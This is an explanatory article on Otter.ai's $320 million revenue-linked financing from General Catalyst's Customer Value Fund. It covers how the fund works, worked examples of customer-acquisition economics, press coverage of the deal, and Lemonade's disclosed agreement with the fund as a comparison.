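# Otter.ai's $320 million financing from General Catalyst

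## Otter.ai, General Catalyst and the ways a young company raises money

Otter.ai is a Californian company that makes an AI notetaker, which records or joins meetings, transcribes them, and writes summaries and task lists. On 20 October 2026 it announced $320 million in financing from General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. Young technology companies mostly raise sums of that size by selling shares, but Otter sold none. Sriram (2026), in *Otter.ai raises $320 million in non-equity financing to expand enterprise business*, reported for Reuters that Otter has to repay the money with interest as its spending on sales and marketing brings in revenue. Whether that is a sensible way to borrow depends on how a subscription company's customers pay and what other financing would have cost.

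Once a user connects a calendar to Otter, the software joins scheduled calls on Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet and appears in the list of participants. It transcribes the conversation as it happens and labels the speakers. Afterwards it can send everyone a summary with action items, and each item the software wrote links back to its source in the transcript. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, also describes a chatbot that answers questions from all of a user's past meetings. Salespeople were among the main early adopters, according to *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth* (Dina, 2026). On its home page, *Otter Meeting Agent*, the company now also offers versions for recruiters, teachers and journalists.

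In January 2025, Otter's free plan gave 300 minutes of transcription a month and limited each conversation to 30 minutes. The Pro plan cost $8.33 per user per month and the Business plan $20, both billed annually in advance. The Enterprise plan, which an organisation buys for its staff under one contract, has a negotiated price and adds company-wide deployment and tighter security controls. For most of its history, Otter reached companies through employees who tried the free version on their own and later paid for more minutes. Raptor Group's *Boosted by the pandemic, meeting transcription service Otter.ai raises $50M* called this a "backdoor entry point to the corporate market". Customers who arrive this way cost little to win, but selling to a whole organisation usually takes salespeople, whom the company must pay well before the first contract brings in money.

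### Founders and earlier funding

Sam Liang and Yun Fu founded the company in 2016 under the name AISense. Liang, the chief executive, has a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford, and at Google he led the team behind the blue dot that marks a user's position on Google Maps. He then started Alohar Mobile, a location-tracking company that Alibaba bought in 2013. He met Fu at Alohar, where Fu ran infrastructure. Liang has said that the idea for Otter came from struggling to keep track of his 30 to 40 meetings a week.

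Sources disagree on how much Otter had raised before October 2026. *会议记录工具Otter.ai获3.2亿美元新融资* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, put the total at about $50 million, while Sacra's profile *Otter* has $70 million and Contrary Research has $73 million. The individual rounds resolve most of the disagreement, since they add up to $73 million. Otter raised $3 million in 2016 and $10 million in 2017. In January 2020 the investment arm of NTT Docomo, a Japanese phone operator, led a further $10 million, which brought the total to $23 million according to VentureBeat's *AISense raises $10 million for AI transcription tool Otter*. The last round came in February 2021, when Otter announced $50 million led by the investment firm Spectrum Equity, including a $10 million convertible note, which is a loan meant to convert into shares at a later funding round.

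Otter had already announced the note the year before the 2021 round. Speeda Edge, a market research service, dates it to January 2020, the same month as the Docomo money and for the same amount. The note and the Docomo money are almost certainly the same $10 million, so adding up the headline numbers counts it twice and gives $73 million. The 2021 round brought in only $40 million of new cash, and the true total is about $63 million, which is also the figure in VentureBeat's *Otter.ai raises $50 million for its AI transcription service*. The three rounds that Contrary Research lists in fact add up to $63 million. The $50 million looks like the 2021 round on its own.

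On that count, the General Catalyst money is about five times everything Otter had raised in its first ten years. Like the shares Otter was selling in 2021, it is partly meant to pay for sales and marketing. Otter had 25 employees that year and planned to triple that number, hire a head of sales and advertise through search and social media.

### General Catalyst

General Catalyst is a venture capital firm that started in Massachusetts in 2000. Such firms collect money from large investors, buy shares in young companies, and count on a few of them growing enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. General Catalyst's investments include Stripe, Canva and the defence company Anduril, and it had more than $40 billion under management by the summer of 2025. In March 2026 it was in early talks to raise roughly $10 billion more, according to Private Equity Wire's *General Catalyst discusses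 raising $10bn across multiple funds*, which cited Bloomberg.

General Catalyst still mostly buys shares. In October 2024, the firm announced roughly $8 billion in capital in *Announcing Fund XII*. About $4.5 billion was for its core venture funds, which buy stakes in companies from their first months through their later growth. Another $1.5 billion was for what it calls creation, which includes starting companies from scratch. The remaining $2 billion was in separately managed accounts, each of which holds money invested for a single client. The chief executive, Hemant Taneja, prefers to call the firm a "global investment and transformation company", but in Fortune's *General Catalyst's Hemant Taneja on AI, LPs, and raising around $8 billion* (2024) he added, "Our core very much is early-stage venture capital".

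Otter's money comes from General Catalyst's Customer Value Fund, which the firm's website presents as an alternative to funding growth with equity. General Catalyst offers the fund to companies that already have a product people want and now need more customers. The firm does not appear among the named investors in any of Otter's earlier rounds.

### Three ways to get $10 million

Take a company that its founders own outright. It has revenue of $2 million a month and needs $10 million.

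It could sell new shares, which is equity financing. Suppose investors agree that the company is worth $90 million as it stands. With their $10 million in the bank it is worth $100 million, so they get a tenth of it. Or it could take an ordinary loan, here for three years at 10% interest with equal monthly payments. The third possibility is revenue-linked financing. An investor advances the $10 million, and the company hands over 10% of its revenue each month until it has paid $12 million in all. The invented terms work out like this:

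| | Founders own | Company owes | Monthly payment at $2 million revenue | Monthly payment if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 90% | Nothing | None | None |
| Loan | 100% | $11.6 million over three years | $323,000 | $323,000 |
| Revenue-linked | 100% | $12 million, no fixed end date | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Equity looks free in the table, and in a bad year it nearly is. If the company fails, the founders owe the investors nothing. The cost turns up when things go well. Should someone later buy the company for $500 million, the new investors' tenth is worth $50 million, which is a great deal to have paid for $10 million of advertising. The shrinking of the founders' share is called dilution, and money raised without it is non-dilutive. (Venture investors also tend to hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders get anything. The example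 leaves that out.)

With a loan, the founders keep the whole company and know the cost in advance. But the payments start at once and don't depend on sales. If the company misses one, the lender may demand the full balance or take whatever the company pledged as security. Banks are also wary of lending to young software companies, which often have no profits and little that a bank could seize and sell.

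Revenue-linked payments rise and fall with sales, which removes the worst danger of the loan but makes the annual cost harder to predict. At $2 million of revenue a month, the company in the example takes five years to pay its $12 million, and the $2 million charge is equivalent to interest of a little under 8% a year. If revenue doubles as soon as the money arrives, the company finishes in two and a half years. The same $2 million charge then amounts to nearly 16% a year, because the company had the use of the money for half as long. This matters to a borrower who expects to grow fast. If revenue collapses, the investor may have to wait or may have other claims on the company, depending on the contract. Contracts also differ in which revenue they count. Some take a share of all the company's revenue, while the Customer Value Fund is repaid from the revenue that its own money helped to bring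 in, so repayment depends heavily on how much those customers pay and how soon.

### Why profitable customers can leave a company short of cash

If a company spends $300 on advertising and salespeople's time to win one subscriber, that $300 is its customer acquisition cost. A subscriber who pays $20 a month covers it in month 15. A customer's lifetime value is what they bring in over the whole time they stay, minus the cost of serving them. If the subscriber stays for three years and costs nothing to serve, that value is $720. Transcription does cost something in computing, however. If it came to $4 a month, the lifetime value would fall to $576 and the company would recover its $300 in month 19, which would still make the customer worth winning.

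If the company wins 1,000 of these customers every month, and we again ignore the cost of service, it spends $300,000 and collects $20,000 in the first month. In the second it spends another $300,000 and collects $40,000. Monthly revenue doesn't cover monthly spending until month 15, and by then the company has had to find $2.1 million, even though every customer is profitable. If nobody cancels, it recovers all of that money by month 29.

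Growing faster increases the cash shortfall. If strong sales after the first year lead the company to seek 2,000 new customers a month, at the same cost per customer, the shortfall reaches about $3.5 million and lasts until month 34. If the company stopped seeking new customers, it would soon have plenty of cash, but it would no longer be growing.

Annual recurring revenue, the usual measure of size for such a business, is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. It does not show how much cash the company has collected or spent. After twelve months at the original pace, the company has 12,000 subscribers at $240 a year, so its annual recurring revenue is $2.88 million. Over those twelve months it collected $1.56 million and spent $3.6 million on winning customers. The $100 million milestone that Otter announced in 2025 in *Otter.ai Breaks $100M ARR Barrier and Transforms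 Business Meetings* is also annual recurring revenue.

When customers pay matters almost as much as how much they pay. A subscriber who pays the year's $240 upfront leaves the company only $60 short, and the renewal in month 13 covers that. This is presumably one reason software companies, including Otter, offer a lower monthly price to people who pay annually. It also means that the $300 customer should not be taken as a description of Otter, even though the $20 monthly price happens to match its Business plan.

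These sums all assumed that customers stay, but some leave. To measure how many stay, companies and their investors track the payments of cohorts, which are groups of customers won in the same period. The 1,000 subscribers from January, for example, pay $20,000 a month between them. A year later, 200 have left and 100 of the others have moved to a $30 plan, so the cohort pays $17,000 a month. Its dollar retention, the share of a cohort's spending that remains after a year, is 85%, although only 80% of the subscribers remain. Dollar retention can exceed 100% when the customers are organisations, because one that started with 50 users may have 150 a year later, and its extra spending can outweigh the loss of several that cancelled.

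Small differences in the cancellation rate decide whether the $300 was well spent. If 5% of a cohort cancels each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. The company recovers its $300 after about 27 months, compared with 15 if nobody cancels. At 7%, the average subscriber stays a little over 14 months and pays $286, so the company never recovers its $300 and each new customer adds to its losses. An ordinary lender would still expect to be repaid. If the advance is repayable only out of what those customers pay, the investor bears some of the loss and so has every reason to study the cohorts before handing over the money.

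## What was agreed in October 2026

When Otter announced the $320 million on 20 October, it said the uses would include enterprise sales, international expansion and product development. Liang called the money "a powerful vote of confidence", as Dina reported, and said it would help Otter build "enterprise agentic workflows". Bipsiq's *Otter.ai Secures $320 Million in Non-Equity Growth Financing From General Catalyst* (2026) describes these as software that turns information from meetings into automated actions in other workplace tools. After a sales call, for example, such software might update the customer's record.

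Liang was plainer with Reuters the same day. "We do need to pay them back," he told Sriram.

General Catalyst got no shares in Otter for its $320 million, and the two sides never had to agree on what Otter was worth. Assuming that General Catalyst took the usual 10% to 20% would therefore give a meaningless valuation of $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. Bipsiq's site also lists a $325 million deal in which investors did buy shares. ASI, a Boston company that makes simulation software, sold them at a valuation of $3 billion, so its new investors got about a tenth of the company.

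Lenders to start-ups sometimes also ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the lender uses them, this dilutes the other owners' stakes. Liang told Sriram that the financing avoids dilution, so it probably includes no warrants, but confirming this would require seeing the contract.

### What Otter plans to do with the money

Most of the plans concern sales. Liang said that Otter would double or triple its sales and marketing budget and expand its still-small sales team. Otter was already hiring for this in April, when it advertised for an *Upmarket Account Executive* (2026), at $180,000 to $200,000 a year, to sell to organisations that typically have more than 2,000 employees. The new salesperson would have to find prospects from scratch, whereas Otter has mostly grown through employees who found the product themselves.

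In July, Otter sought to hire a *Senior Solution Architect* (2026), at $189,000 to $248,000, to run product trials for customers whose contracts would be worth from $200,000 to more than $1 million a year. At the Business plan's price of $20 per user a month, a $200,000 contract would need about 830 users, but Otter negotiates its enterprise prices, so the real number may be quite different. Customers of this size appoint committees to evaluate the software, which delays the first payment.

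Otter has also hired a chief marketing officer, Alex Gay, who previously worked at Adobe and at Grammarly (now called Superhuman), which also took money from the Customer Value Fund. In *Otter.ai Names Alex Gay Chief Marketing Officer*, Liang said Gay would help "build a marketing engine to match our growth".

Otter aims to at least double its enterprise revenue in 2027, and Liang hopes to triple it. He said that enterprise is already the fastest-growing part of the business and that organisations are less likely to drop Otter because whole teams use it together. Otter has to turn scattered use by employees into company contracts. Many prospects already have employees on Otter, including, by the company's count, about 86% of the Fortune 500.

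Otter also wants to market more heavily abroad. Its biggest market is the United States, followed by Canada, Britain and India, all places where much business takes place in English. The software now also handles Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, so Otter has a product to sell in countries where an English-language notetaker had little appeal.

Product development fits less well with the way Otter will repay the money. Liang tied repayment to revenue from sales and marketing, and the fund couldn't trace particular customers' payments to an engineer's salary. Most likely, the fund will cover marketing that Otter would otherwise have paid for itself, which leaves more of Otter's own revenue for engineers. The contract may also simply allow some spending on the product.

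Liang said the fund could provide more once Otter has spent the first $320 million. Sriram reported this as a possibility, not a commitment. Otter also plans to go public eventually, but Liang wants to build up enterprise revenue first and gave no date.

Borrowing first and selling shares later could let Otter's present owners keep more of the company. If Otter were worth $1 billion today, selling $320 million of new shares would give the buyers about 24% of it. If Otter grew until it was worth $3 billion, the same sale would give them less than 10%. (Both valuations are invented.) But Otter owes the fund money in the meantime, and if the company doesn't grow, the owners may wish they had sold shares in 2026.

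### What the two companies have not disclosed

The contract is not public, and neither company has said what Otter will pay for the money. Otter may be paying interest, perhaps with a cap on the total that the fund can collect. At 10% a year, for example, interest on the full $320 million would be $32 million annually, which is a lot for a company that passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue only in 2025.

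That calculation assumes that Otter has the whole sum. Sriram wrote that Otter had "closed" the financing, which normally means that the agreement is in force, but the cash may not have arrived all at once. It seems more likely that the $320 million is a limit that Otter draws against as it spends. If Otter tripled a hypothetical sales and marketing budget of $40 million a year to $120 million, the money would last two years and eight months even if the fund paid for all of it. Otter would have little reason to pay interest on hundreds of millions of dollars before it needed them.

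It is also not public what share of revenue Otter has pledged, or which revenue counts. Which revenue counts matters more for Otter than for most companies, because so many of its prospective customers already use the product. For example, an organisation where 40 employees pay for Otter on their own might sign a contract for 1,000. The fund's money may have paid for the salesperson who won the contract, but 40 of those users were already paying. If the whole contract counts as new revenue, Otter gives up part of what it would have earned anyway.

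The largest gap in Liang's account is whether Otter must repay the full amount even if the new customers bring in too little, or owes only a share of what those customers pay. Suppose Otter spends $100 million of the fund's money and the customers it wins pay only $70 million before they leave. If Otter owes the full amount, it has to find the other $30 million, plus interest, from the rest of its business. If it owes only a share, the fund loses at least $30 million. "We do need to pay them back" sounds more like an unconditional debt, but an interview remark is weak evidence of the contract's terms.

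Liang also declined to tell Sriram how much enterprise revenue Otter has, which makes the plan to double it hard to assess. The following calculations use the invented budget that rises by $80 million a year and assume that all of the increase goes on enterprise sales. If enterprise revenue is now $20 million, doubling it adds $20 million a year, and Otter needs four years to recover one year's extra spending. If it is now $50 million, recovery takes about 19 months. Both calculations ignore the cost of serving the customers and assume that none of them leave.

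Liang would not disclose what share of users pay, either. The Pro plan, the cheaper of the two with a published price, cost about $100 a year in early 2025. At that price, $100 million of annual recurring revenue could come from at most about a million subscribers, which gives a rough upper estimate of one in 40 of the 40 million users Otter reports. The share could be higher if revenue has grown a lot since 2025 or if many customers get discounts, and lower if many are on more expensive plans.

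Sources differ on what the 40 million figure means. Dina wrote that more than 40 million people "now use" Otter. 杨 described it as the total number of people who have ever used the product, up from 25 million a year earlier, which would include everyone who tried it once and left. 杨 also noted that Otter has not disclosed how many people use it each month or how many stop. Those numbers matter much more to the fund than the 40 million, and General Catalyst has presumably seen them.

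### How news outlets described the deal

Sriram and Bipsiq both used "non-equity" in their headlines. Dina wrote that Otter "raises $320M", 杨 wrote that it had obtained new financing, and the payments news site PYMNTS used "secures" in *Otter Secures $320 Million to Turn AI Notetaker Into Enterprise Knowledge Engine* (2026). None of the five headlines mentioned repayment, but Sriram and Bipsiq explained it correctly in their articles.

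Dina's article is the most misleading of these. He wrote that Otter had raised the money and quoted Liang on the vote of confidence, but never mentioned that Otter has to pay it back. Almost the only hint is that General Catalyst is missing from his list of Otter's backers. Yet a month earlier, in *Heidi raises $340m at a $900m valuation*, Dina (2026) had reported that only $100 million of the money raised by Heidi, which makes software that writes up doctors' notes, was equity, and that the rest was non-dilutive money from General Catalyst. Even so, that headline could mislead readers into dividing $340 million by $900 million and concluding that investors bought 38% of Heidi, when they bought about 11%.

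Liang's description of the financing as a "vote of confidence" is partly fair. General Catalyst would hardly advance this much without believing that Otter's new customers will pay enough to cover it. But unlike an investor who buys shares, the fund can do well if customers keep paying for a few years, even if Otter never becomes a company that stock market investors want to own.

杨 called the money non-dilutive, which is accurate but leaves out the debt, since a research grant is also non-dilutive and doesn't require repayment. He added that the fund earns its return from the results of marketing. Readers can infer from this that General Catalyst expects something back, but not that Otter also owes the original sum. Dina, Bipsiq and PYMNTS all used the term "growth financing", which could describe either a loan or a sale of shares.

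杨 also listed the $320 million alongside the money Otter had raised before and dated the "previous round" to 2021, as if the new financing were the next round. Companies encourage this way of counting. When the AI video company Mirage (2026) announced $75 million from the same fund in March, it said the money brought its "total funding" to more than $175 million. Counted that way, Otter's total would be about $383 million, of which it would have to pay back more than four-fifths.

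## How General Catalyst's Customer Value Fund works

KV Mohan founded the Customer Value Fund and runs it with Pranav Singhvi. Mohan had earlier sold one start-up to the software company Palantir and shut down another, according to his profile on the firm's website, *KV Mohan*. The fund began around 2018 and attracted little notice for several years. By 2024 it had financed more than 40 companies, according to Singhvi in Axios' *General Catalyst offers startups a new alternative*. The firm explains the idea behind the fund most fully in its 2023 essay *The Unbundling of "Growth" Equity*.

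### Why General Catalyst thinks companies shouldn't sell shares to pay for marketing

General Catalyst's argument starts with the cash shortage that growth causes, which most subscription companies cover by repeatedly selling shares. The firm writes that most founders own less than 20% of their company by the time it goes public, whereas Microsoft's founders still owned almost four-fifths. Microsoft is an extreme comparison because it made profits early and barely needed outside investors.

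A company that spends $10 million on engineers may end up with something worth nothing or worth billions. General Catalyst argues that if the company instead spends the money on marketing a product that plenty of people already buy, it can predict within a range what it will get back over two or three years. People who buy shares in young companies risk losing their whole investment because they may make many times their money. A company that sells them shares to pay for advertising therefore gives up part of everything it will ever build to fund fairly safe spending.

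A loan is cheaper than selling shares, but its payments are fixed, while the revenue from new customers varies. General Catalyst likens this mismatch to the one at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after investing deposits that customers could withdraw at any time in long-term bonds.

General Catalyst concludes that marketing should have its own kind of financing, just as shops borrow against their stock and manufacturers against their machines. The comparison is imperfect because a failed advertising campaign, unlike a machine, leaves a lender nothing to seize and sell. Whoever finances advertising therefore has to rely on money from the customers it brings in.

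The firm also proposes a measure of profit called EBITCAC, which excludes customer acquisition cost. General Catalyst argues that this spending is a discretionary investment, but that is only partly true. A company that loses a fifth of its customers every year has to spend part of its marketing budget replacing them just to stay the same size.

### What the fund advances and what it takes back

The fund advances up to 80% of a company's sales and marketing budget, and the company pays the rest. In return, the fund takes a share of the revenue from customers gained through that spending, up to a cap. After that, the company keeps all the revenue from those customers.

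The essay did not explain how the fund sets the cap. In *Customer Value SaaS Financing*, a 2023 blog post, Cummings guessed that the fund might want twice its money back over five to seven years. Singhvi corrected him in the comments, writing that the fund treats the customers won in each month or quarter as a cohort and bases the cap on their gross margin, which is what they pay minus the cost of serving them. Cummings also heard from a friend that the fund aims for 12% to 14% interest and gets its money back in 12 to 18 months. This is second-hand, but it fits Singhvi's description much better than Cummings's first guess did.

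Suppose a company spends $1 million on marketing in January, of which the fund advances $800,000. The fund takes 80% of the January cohort's gross margin until it has collected $880,000. (These terms are invented.) The outcome depends on how the cohort does:

| January cohort | Gross margin per month | Fund's share per month | Fund collects in all | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | $55,000 | $44,000 | $880,000 | 20 months |
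| Half as good | $27,500 | $22,000 | $880,000 | 40 months |
| Half as good, and everyone cancels after a year | $27,500 | $22,000 | $264,000 | 12 months |

In the first case, the fund's $80,000 profit amounts to interest of a little under 12% a year. In the second, the fund waits twice as long for the same $80,000, and the rate falls to a little under 6%. In the third, it loses $536,000.

The second case would look different if the cap were a yearly rate. General Catalyst's essay describes the cap as a fixed amount, but Singhvi described it as a maximum cost of capital, which could mean a rate. If the fund could keep collecting until it had earned the same rate of about 12%, the company would pay about $980,000 over nearly four years. When revenue from customers comes in slowly, the money gets cheaper for the company under a fixed amount but costs more dollars under a rate, so a company should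 find out which kind of cap the contract has before signing.

### Who bears the loss

General Catalyst writes in the essay that "GC owns the downside" and that the company it funds "never comes out of pocket" to repay it. Axios gave the same account in 2024, reporting that a company that wins no new customers in a given month or quarter doesn't repay the money it received for that period. Both descriptions come from the firm or its managers, but Singhvi's reply to Cummings was specific enough that the claim is probably more than a slogan.

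It is still a little too generous. In the third case above, the fund bears most of the loss on the marketing, but the company put in $200,000 of its own money and got back only $66,000. The company also bears the consequences of having planned around the campaign. For example, it may have hired salespeople whom it now has to pay or dismiss.

Liang's remark that Otter does need to pay the fund back seems to contradict this, although he also told Sriram that repayment would come as the marketing generates revenue, which is how the fund says it works. For both statements to be true, the contract would have to require Otter to hand over only a share of what the new customers pay, up to the cap. It could not set a date by which Otter must pay off the rest, or give the fund a claim on Otter's other revenue or property. The "interest" would then be the fund's profit if the customers pay enough.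 Some American mortgages have a similar limit. If the owner stops paying, the lender can take the house but cannot pursue the owner for any remaining debt.

Such a contract could still make Otter pay with its own money in some cases, for example if it misreported its sales or moved customers onto new contracts to avoid sharing their payments. Those clauses would only protect the fund against cheating. But a clause that made the whole balance due when sales missed a target would shift the ordinary risk of failed marketing back to Otter.

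Who bears a loss also depends on whether the fund can recover one cohort's shortfall from another. If customers from one quarter leave the fund $3 million short and those from the next pay well beyond their cap, the fund might take the missing $3 million from the second group, in which case Otter would cover the loss. Axios's description implies that each period is settled separately, but a $320 million contract may well have been negotiated differently.

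A contract can legally be a debt and still limit repayment to revenue from particular customers, so the word "debt" doesn't show whether Otter's terms differ from the fund's usual ones. *Félix Raised $200 Million in a Series C Anchored by a16z Equity* (2026), from the hedge fund news site HedgeCo, reported that the fund had provided a $113 million "debt facility" to Félix, a money-transfer company. Singhvi and Mohan prefer to present their financing as neither equity nor traditional debt, as in The Information's *General Catalyst's Novel VC Fund, Creator Economy Shift, AI Inference Cost Prediction* (2025). Otter most likely has roughly the fund's usual terms, and Liang was probably describing what he expects to happen.

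### Which companies qualify

In 2024, companies in the program typically spent $2 million to $20 million a month on sales and marketing and had $30 million to $750 million in yearly revenue, according to Axios. Most had not previously taken money from General Catalyst. Companies also need a customer acquisition record that the fund can study. Singhvi told Cummings that some companies take 9 to 12 months to earn back their marketing costs and others take as long as 36 to 40 months, and that the fund has little preference between them if the customers' lifetime value justifies the wait.

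Otter's revenue is within that range. Its marketing budget is not public. If the fund pays for 80% of that budget and Otter uses the $320 million over three years, Otter would spend about $133 million a year on sales and marketing, more than the $100 million in annual recurring revenue it announced in 2025. Either Otter has grown a great deal since then, the money will last much longer than three years, or the fund is covering more than its usual share.

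The fund has also made much bigger deals since 2024. In September 2026 it agreed to provide more than $1.3 billion to Motive, a fleet management software company with over $600 million in annual recurring revenue. Motive then withdrew its plan to go public, and Singhvi joined its board, according to The Next Web's *Motive pulls its IPO filing after raising $1.3bn from General Catalyst* (2026). A board seat gives the fund some say in how a company is run. Investors who buy shares usually ask for one, but ordinary lenders rarely get one.

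### The fund's size and investors

General Catalyst doesn't publish an exact size for the fund, which is separate from its venture funds. Singhvi told Axios in 2024 that it managed a ten-figure sum, meaning at least $1 billion, and was advancing at least $100 million a month. Mohan's profile also gives the size as "ten figures". After the Motive financing, the total is probably several billion dollars, although Motive may draw its money over many years.

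There have been at least two Customer Value Funds. The first raised $604 million from four institutional investors, according to InforCapital's *General Catalyst Customer Value Fund*, a profile in an investment fund database. That figure may be unreliable, because the profile lists CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, as an investor in the first fund, while CalPERS reports a stake in the second.

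CalPERS's figures are the best public evidence of how the fund has done. CalPERS committed $280.5 million to Customer Value Fund II, which dates from 2023, and had paid in $144.4 million by June 2025. The fund's internal rate of return by then was 14.0% a year after fees and 17.3% before fees. Most of CalPERS's private lending funds earned between 10% and 20%, so this looks like a fairly ordinary return for lending, although CalPERS classifies the fund as private equity.

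Only $8.3 million had come back in cash. The rest of the return was an estimate of what the fund's advances were still worth. The low cash return may not be a concern, since a fund that is repaid quickly can advance the money again instead of returning it to investors. But the estimate depends on how long other companies' customers will keep paying, and CalPERS takes it from General Catalyst's own statements.

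The 17.3% is also higher than the 12% to 14% that Cummings's friend mentioned. The fund may charge more than he heard, or it may borrow part of what it advances, which would raise its investors' return above what the companies pay.

A year later the stake was worth $189.4 million and had returned 18.1% over the previous twelve months, according to CalPERS's *Public Equity Ending Market Value & Performance Summary (By Portfolio)*, which also covers private holdings. Over the same period, three of General Catalyst's 2024 venture funds returned more than 50%. This supports the firm's point about the cost of shares: when companies do well, investors who bought their shares earn far more than the Customer Value Fund does. But the year was unusually good, and one of those three funds had been showing a small loss in June 2025.

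### Objections to this kind of financing

The simplest objection is that a company could take out a loan instead. Two years after his first post, Cummings (2025) asked in *Customer Value Financing Part 2* why so few others had copied General Catalyst. He answered that growing companies can already get venture debt, which is lending to start-ups by banks and specialised firms. A loan is easy to explain, and nobody has to negotiate and audit which customers count.

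A bank loan may also be cheaper. If a company could borrow from a bank at 10% and the fund charges 13%, it would pay the fund an extra $300,000 a year on $10 million in exchange for not having to repay the money if the marketing fails. A company that is sure of its marketing has little reason to pay extra for that protection, so the fund has to be good at spotting companies that want it because they privately doubt their marketing will work.

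A loan may not be a realistic alternative for Otter. Lenders that base loans on subscription revenue usually offer 20% to 33% of it, according to Cummings's first post. On Otter's $100 million, that comes to at most $33 million, about a tenth of what General Catalyst has agreed to provide.

The fund may also lead companies to spend too much. Singhvi wrote that he and his colleagues often encourage companies to increase their marketing, because many have held back for lack of cash. That is sometimes good advice, but the fund can profit from extra marketing that loses the company money. Suppose $1 million of marketing wins 1,000 customers, each of whom brings in $1,500 over the time they stay. A second million, aimed at people who are harder to persuade, wins only 600 more, who bring in $900,000. The company loses money on the second million, but all 1,600 customers together bring in $2.4 million,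 easily enough to repay the fund's advance of 80% of the total budget, plus 10% of that advance. The second million therefore doubles the fund's profit from $80,000 to $160,000 and cuts the company's from $420,000 to $240,000.

The fund's defence is that the company sets its own budget and pays a fifth of it, and that the fund will lose money if the company overspends by enough. But the company can waste a good deal of money before the fund loses any. A company can protect itself by checking what its last million dollars of spending brought in, since the average for the cohort will hide the overspending.

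It is also hard to tell which customers the marketing won. Someone may see an advertisement in March, hear about the product from a colleague in May and subscribe in June. Cummings expected the fund to avoid the problem by counting all new customers, and Singhvi's description of cohorts suggests that it does. Counting all of them doesn't raise the most that a company can pay, which is capped, but it makes the fund's promise to bear the loss less valuable. If a product spreads mainly by word of mouth, a campaign could fail completely and the company would still repay the advance, using payments from people who would have subscribed anyway. This should matter more to Otter than to most borrowers, because it has grown mostly by word of mouth.

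The most serious objection for Otter is that its future customers may differ from its past ones, and the fund can predict the return on marketing only if they are similar. Otter wants to sell to large organisations and in more countries, and its long record with individual subscribers is little evidence of how either will go. General Catalyst's essay lists "new markets" among the risks that companies should fund by selling shares. The firm could reply that the fund will cover Otter's established marketing and free Otter's own cash for the experiments, but Liang's plans for the marketing budget largely concern enterprise sales and foreign markets.

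The fund can limit its losses by advancing money in stages and stopping if a cohort of customers brings in less revenue than expected. This works best when customers pay soon after they see an advertisement. A large organisation may take many months to sign, and by then the fund could have paid for several more quarters of selling. A recession would also hurt many of the companies it finances at once, so spreading the money across dozens of them only partly reduces this risk.

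Some similar lenders have run into trouble. Clearco, a Canadian company that offered start-ups financing without taking shares, expanded quickly and won an investment from SoftBank in 2021. By the end of 2023 it had laid off staff, retreated to North America and cut its range to a single product, Axios reported. Its competitor Pipe gave up direct lending the same year. Axios blamed the lenders' rising funding costs and the instability of the start-ups they served. The Customer Value Fund deals with larger companies and has at least some long-term money from a pension fund, so it is probably safer than they were. However, CalPERS reports only the fund's overall return, which could conceal a few bad deals among many good ones. If losses elsewhere forced the fund to slow its advances, Otter might have to pay for a much larger sales team by itself.

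## Lemonade: the contract whose terms are public

Lemonade sells renters, home, pet and car insurance through an app, mostly in the United States. It has taken marketing money from General Catalyst since 2023. Because its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, it has to file its important contracts and report every quarter on what it owes. Otter is a private company and has to do neither, so Lemonade's agreement is the best available guide to what Otter may have signed. The guide is imperfect because people cancel insurance and software for different reasons, and because General Catalyst, one of Lemonade's early backers, already knew the company well.

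Some of the terms are still secret. BamSEC's *Lemonade Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts, includes several versions of the agreement, each almost 40 pages long. Lemonade withheld details it treats as confidential from at least two of them.

### How the agreement works

Lemonade explained in June 2023 that it made the arrangement with General Catalyst because it needed about 24 months to earn back what it spent on winning a customer. Traditional insurers avoid this wait by using independent agents, who find customers at their own expense and then collect a commission, usually 10% to 20% of the premiums, for as long as the customer stays. Lemonade sells mostly without agents. Under the arrangement, which Lemonade calls "Synthetic Agents", the fund pays for finding customers as an agent would, but stops collecting after two or three years.

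At the start of each month, General Catalyst advances 50% to 80% of what Lemonade plans to spend on advertising. Lemonade pays General Catalyst a share of the premiums from that month's new customers until General Catalyst has recovered the advance and earned 16% a year on it. After that, Lemonade keeps everything those customers pay.

The number 16 has a second meaning in the agreement. When Lemonade announced the deal, it said the investors would receive up to 16% of a cohort's premiums. This share determines how fast they collect, while the 16% a year limits how much they can earn. If a cohort pays $25 million in premiums in its first year, the investors get at most $4 million of it that year.

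The contract sets this share of premiums in two steps. The company multiplies the cohort's premiums by a fixed percentage to get the "reference income", then pays the investors their share of that income. These terms appear in Law Insider's *Reference Income definition*, a collection of contract clauses that doesn't name the companies involved but whose wording matches Lemonade's agreement. The public text leaves the fixed percentage blank, but it is probably 20%. If the investors take 80% of the income, just as they advance up to 80% of the spending, they get 80% of 20%, which is the 16% of premiums that Lemonade announced.

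The first agreement offered up to $150 million over 18 months. Lemonade extended it in January 2024, for another $140 million through the end of 2025, and again in February 2025, for $200 million to spend in 2026. Lemonade said at the first extension that the other material terms had not changed. Lemonade's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended in June 2026, still lists a 16% return.

That is more than the 12% to 14% that Cummings heard from his friend, and close to the 17.3% before fees that CalPERS reported for the second Customer Value Fund. If other companies pay about as much as Lemonade, the fund could earn that return without borrowing any of the money it advances.

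### One cohort, year by year

Suppose Lemonade spends $10 million on advertising in one month, of which the fund advances $8 million. The new customers bring in $5 million of reference income in their first year, and that income falls by 15% a year as some of them leave. The fund takes 80% of it. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that Lemonade pays once a year and that the unpaid balance grows by 16% before each payment. In millions of dollars:

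| Year | Cohort's income | Fund's 80% share | Owed before payment | Lemonade pays | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 9.28 | 4.00 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3.40 | 6.12 | 3.40 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 2.89 | 3.16 | 2.89 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3.07 | 2.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Lemonade clears the debt in year four, after paying about $10.6 million on the $8 million it borrowed. In practice it pays every month, which brings the balance down sooner, so it would finish in a little under three years and pay about $9.7 million. That fits Lemonade's prediction of two to three years.

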